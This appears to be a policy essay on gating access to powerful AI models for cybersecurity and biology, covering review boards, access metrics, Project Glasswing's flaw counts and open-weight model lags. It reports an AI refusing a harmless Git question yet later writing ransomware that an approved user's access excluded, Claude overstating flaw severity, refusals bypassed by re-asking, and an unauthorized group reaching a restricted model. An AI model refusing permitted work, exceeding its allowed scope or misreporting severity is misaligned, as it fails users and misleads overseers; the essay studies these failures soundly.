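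Reformers have wanted a more independent system in biology for some time. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposed a new body to protect American leadership in the life sciences. GAO notes that members of both houses of Congress introduced bills in March 2025 to create an oversight board that would review and approve federal funding for high-risk research. The board in the Risky Research Review Act would have eight members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*. A board that approves funding could stop an agency from paying for a project, unlike the body in the July policy.

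An AI review board could take the same form or sit inside a university or company. Stanford University has tried a local version by requiring applicants for AI research grants to discuss their projects' risks to society with a panel before receiving the money. More than half of the researchers later felt the process had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging, although researchers' opinions of a review don't show whether it prevented any harm.

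Cost is a good reason not to review every user, but the riskiest users are few enough that it is a poor reason to exempt them. If five people each spend two hours on an application, a provider with 300 organisations in its highest tiers would need 3,000 hours, or about two full-time staff, to review them all every year. Reviewing 50,000 ordinary security workers in the same way would take nearly 300 staff. NIH's delegated review suggests a compromise in which one trained person approves routine work and the whole board sees only the difficult cases.

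Delay is harder to fix because Anthropic has released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 since June, so a 90-day review could easily end with permission to use a model the company has already replaced. A board should therefore approve the people and the kind of work, and review them again only when a new model is much more capable. The board should also have a deadline, because the history of the July policy shows how long officials can take to replace a set of rules while projects wait.

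Licensing would put the legal burden on the provider. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful models and be able to revoke licences. The threat of losing a licence would matter far more to a large company than a $1 million fine. But large companies can afford the lawyers, and a licence written around their existing procedures would keep smaller competitors out. The agency would depend on the industry for most of its expertise, which makes regulatory capture a realistic worry.

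Private certification would be quicker to set up. An auditor could check once a year that a provider verifies applicants, answers appeals and acts on alerts. As with model evaluators, someone other than the provider, such as a public body, should choose the auditor.

For now, the most practical arrangement is probably to certify each provider's whole programme and have an independent board oversee the few projects that could contribute to many deaths. Requiring a licence would be worth the burden if providers repeatedly failed their audits and kept operating anyway. Ordinary security work needs only a responsible person at the customer organisation and a fair appeals process.

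### Who does what in one deployment

The bank whose in-house testers use Claude to attack a copy of its login page, for example, should name a person and a deputy in each row of the table before the first test. The table goes somewhat further than Anthropic's requirements.

| Duty | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Anthropic approves the bank, and the bank's head of security approves each test | Write down the targets, the permitted actions and the end date |
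| Operates | The tester on duty | Starts the agents and keeps them to the approved test |
| Watches | A colleague who isn't running the test | Follows the alerts and compares the agents' actions with the approval |
| Can stop it | The tester, the colleague, the head of security and Anthropic | Any of them can stop the test without asking, but only the head of security can restart it |
| Reports | The head of security, or the deputy if the head of security is involved | Tells Anthropic and anyone harmed within 24 hours, and any regulator the law requires |
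| Answers for harm | The bank for its testers, agents and stolen accounts, and Anthropic for careless vetting or safeguards that didn't work as described | Agree on this in the contract and carry insurance for it |

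## Judging whether restricted access works

To find out whether an access programme does more good than harm, a provider has to measure what genuine users gain from it and what malicious users obtain despite its controls. It can then compare the result with giving everyone access and with refusing everyone. Assigning every duty to a named person is not a substitute for this comparison.

### Five things to count

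| Measure | How to count it | What Anthropic publishes about its cybersecurity programme |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals among genuine users | Have outside experts judge a random sample of approved users' blocked requests | One benchmark result by tier, and an admission that safeguards still block some allowed work |
| Misuse by approved users | Investigate flagged sessions and a random sample of the rest | Apparently no regular count |
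| Waiting time | Report the median and the slowest tenth | Targets, and a note that Red Team reviews are missing theirs |
| Genuine applicants refused | Follow up refused applicants and count those who later prove legitimate | Apparently nothing |
| Useful work done | Count the flaws that people fixed, and how many users installed the fixes | Detailed counts for open-source software, and survey totals for partners |

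A provider should publish these figures together, because it can improve any one of them by making another worse. It could eliminate misuse by rejecting every applicant, or it could eliminate waiting times by approving them all. A report of no misuse also means little unless the provider states how many sessions its staff checked.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish its refusals, so outsiders can't estimate what share of honest applicants either company turns away. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, so it could easily start by counting those who then succeed with better evidence. This would give a rough count of its mistaken refusals, though a few of these applicants may be forgers who improved their documents.

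The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes the benchmark, which tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users with Defense Access. They blocked none for users with Red Team Access, and the model completed 34, the same number as without safeguards. Red Team Access, the highest of these permissions, clearly works. But the result doesn't separate tasks that Defense Access should allow from those it should block, so blocking 46 could be excellent or poor performance.

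### Project Glasswing

The best evidence of benefit comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced the project on April 7 with partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and committed up to $100 million in free use (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

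Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026) reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is useful because one organisation examined similar code with both models, although it may have searched harder the second time.

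By October, Anthropic put the total for April to July at at least 129,000 verified flaws. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and the company expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check these numbers because, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own software without anyone else seeing.

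Open-source software is easier to check. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found there, which gave these totals on November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, the people who look after each project | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
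| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers have fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Many are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic has been open about this problem and describes human review as the step that limits how quickly it can report flaws.

VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, is much harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes, just 15 more than in September. But KIberblick found that the 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, whereas the dashboard's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The dashboard's count was 421 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), so maintainers fixed about 208 more flaws in two months, far more than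 15, though Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 new candidates in the same period.

VulnCheck's criticism of quality is better supported. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy rate covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, which were one-sixth of the total, and 3,225 of its reports went to maintainers without that review. Claude also overstates the severity of flaws. Among those that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

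Attackers have exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck treats this as evidence that the danger was overstated. It may be, but the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected in June that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The ledger partly answers the first objection, since it lets outsiders check later that Anthropic didn't rewrite a finding. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April, from both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Mythos seems to have been a real advance, though not the only one.

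Some of the benefit didn't depend on the restricted model. Companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by May. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, which is faster than asking a volunteer to do it. Glasswing's partners could have found the same flaws if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, but the restriction gave them time to fix those flaws before attackers had the model.

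### Blocked work, loose limits and a leak

In April 2026 a security researcher asked Claude Code about new configuration options in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software, and Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes applying to the Cyber Verification Program and getting approval a few days later. The approval still ruled out ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay, but Claude Code wrote some when Helton then asked for it.

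So Helton was refused harmless help as an ordinary user and given forbidden help as an approved one. One person's experience from before the three tiers can't show how often either mistake happens now, but it does show why a provider should test what approved accounts can do as well as who can get one. Helton also thought the vetting "wasn't exactly robust".

The clearest failure of restricted access involved a small group on a private Discord channel who had never applied for it. They reached Mythos Preview on the day it launched, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier leak. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no evidence of any effect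 on its core systems. But they still had access about two weeks later, and a criminal group could have done a lot of harm in that time.

Granting access to more partners gives attackers more places to break in. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), Justin Beals of the security start-up Strike Graph warns that organisations with access become high-value targets.

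There is less evidence about biology. Panjabi (2026) reports in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that Anthropic has disclosed five cases of biological misuse and banned the accounts. One user was studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. These cases concern Anthropic's models generally, so they don't show how often vetted biologists misuse their access.

### When an ungated model catches up

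Restricting access to a model protects people only while attackers can't get a comparable model elsewhere. The most likely alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer can't withdraw it or monitor private copies, and users can often remove its refusals.

In May, the research group Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models in general capability by an average of four months since January. The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3.

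AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI tested an earlier model than Epoch did, GLM-5.2, and used different tasks, so Epoch's later figure doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

If a lag of six to seven months held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would have appeared in October or November 2026. But AISI cautioned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump in April. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models with similar skills within six to twelve months. Restricting access to Mythos Preview will therefore probably stop being useful soon, while restricting access to the newer Mythos 5.2 should remain useful for several more months.

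Once an open-weight model catches up, its safeguards do little to prevent misuse. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-security or dual-use biology tasks from the non-profit SaferAI. Price isn't much of an obstacle either. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

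A provider should therefore set a date to review each access restriction, and loosen the restriction once an unrestricted model can do the same work, because after that the checks will mostly inconvenience honest applicants.

### What a delay is worth

For software, the value of delaying wider access depends on how much defenders can fix before the delay ends. Suppose they fix 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month. They would fix about 27% in three months and about 47% in six months before attackers get a similar model. If they fix only 2% a month, they would fix about 11% in six months and only about 22% in a full year. Helping maintainers fix flaws faster can therefore do more good than extending the restriction.

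A fix also has to reach users quickly, because anyone who can read it can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. If the update arrives weeks after the fix, part of the defenders' head start is wasted.

Biology has no equivalent of a software update that makes a dangerous virus harmless everywhere. Someone who obtains good instructions during a lapse can keep them for years. Panjabi points out that a person still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and AI hasn't removed those barriers. A delay is valuable if governments use it to strengthen those barriers, for example by screening more DNA orders. But the new federal screening rules don't take full effect until October 2027, so a restriction that ends in six months would end too soon. Because a single pandemic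 could kill millions, even a modest reduction in risk for a few months may be worthwhile, but the case for a lasting restriction is stronger in biology than in software.

Delaying access to an image model gives defenders very little to fix when the danger is child sexual abuse images. Better detection tools might arrive in the meantime, but each image does harm as soon as somebody makes it, so a six-month delay mainly prevents the images that people would have made in those six months. Offenders can already adapt open image models, which limits how many images one company's refusal prevents. Companies should still refuse, because producing such an image is wrong in itself, even if another tool would have made it.

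### Open access, a gate or refusal

Suppose a new model would be worth $1,000 to each of 10,000 honest security workers over six months. Twenty attackers also want it, and each would use it to do $2 million of damage. A gate would cost $1 million to run and would admit 90% of the honest workers and two of the attackers. The results below are in millions of dollars, compared with refusing everyone.

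| Assumption | Open access | Gate | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | −30 | +4 | 0 |
| The gate admits five attackers instead of two | −30 | −2 | 0 |
| Each attacker would do $5 million of damage | −90 | −2 | 0 |
| 95% of the damage would happen anyway, with an open-weight model | +8 | +7.8 | 0 |

With the starting numbers, open access brings $10 million of benefit and $40 million of damage. Restricting access reduces the benefit to $9 million and the damage to $4 million, and still comes out ahead after its running costs.

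The gate's accuracy matters most here, because the programme is worse than refusing everyone if the gate admits more than four of the twenty attackers. A provider can also test this accuracy by submitting false applications. Without such a test, the provider may not know whether it should run the programme.

Open access is the better choice only if more than about 94% of the damage would happen anyway. At 80%, restricted access is still worth $7.2 million, compared with $2 million for open access. So the existence of a fairly good open-weight model isn't a reason to abandon restricted access, particularly if many attackers don't know how to run the model.

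The last row assumes that honest workers can't switch to the open-weight model. If they can switch as easily as attackers can, the provider's choice makes little difference to anyone, and the provider wastes most of the money it spends on the gate.

For biological weapons, the ranking depends almost entirely on the size of the harm. At $10 billion of damage per attacker, with the other numbers unchanged, the gate would beat refusal only if it admitted fewer than one attacker in 25,000. No provider could show that its gate is that accurate, which is a good reason to refuse the most dangerous requests even from people who are probably scientists.

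### Does the life-science comparison hold?

An inspector can order a laboratory to destroy a virus sample, but nobody can recall a model's answer once users have copied it. The model itself is more like the sample, because a provider that keeps it on controlled servers can cut off a customer. Anyone can email a gene sequence, so governments began checking the companies that turn sequences into DNA. Panjabi wants more screening at these companies and at automated laboratories. Software has no equivalent step where screening could happen, because an exploit can do damage as soon as somebody runs it.

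Speed is another difference, because a federal body can take 90 days to review a risky experiment, while a provider has to decide on millions of requests as they arrive. Supporters of the comparison can answer that a biosafety committee approves a project without watching each step of the work. A provider can likewise take its time approving the people and the project, then let software check each request. AI access tiers are also easier to test than a biosafety committee, because a company can run the same 50 tasks at every tier and count the errors.

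The comparison with biology is weakest on who holds the power. US biology policy works largely through public money, so a university that breaks the rules can lose its grants, but the rules largely miss privately funded laboratories. AI companies rely mostly on private money, so similar rules could miss them too. The company that vets a customer also sells to it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that these companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm that Anthropic turns down may lose business to one that it approves. Anthropic seems to recognise part of the problem, since its launch announcement for Glasswing suggested that an independent body might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term.

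Biologists also belong to an older profession, with degrees, institutions and safety officers that a reviewer can check. Penetration testers have certificates, but content moderators and AI evaluators have few equivalents. Even in biology, though, the role of biosafety officer had no standard definition when Gillum and Vogel wrote in 2022, which narrows the contrast. A new profession can start with references and examples of past work while it develops better credentials.

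Helton suggests banking as a parallel. Banks have to verify each customer's identity, learn their normal activity, and examine riskier customers more closely. Like AI providers, they are mostly private companies that handle a huge number of requests, and the law can hold them responsible for ignoring obvious crime. Banking is probably a better guide than biology to monitoring accounts, but biology remains the better guide to reviewing the few most dangerous projects, because banks don't have to judge whether an experiment could start a pandemic.

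AI companies could also follow biosecurity officials in agreeing beforehand what evidence would make them act. In 2023 Panjabi had to decide whether to alert the US president after bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found nothing unusual and waited. A provider could set similar triggers before it opens a programme. For example, it might commit to suspending new approvals if more than one in ten false applications succeed, and to reviewing the access restrictions within two weeks if an open-weight model matches the restricted one.
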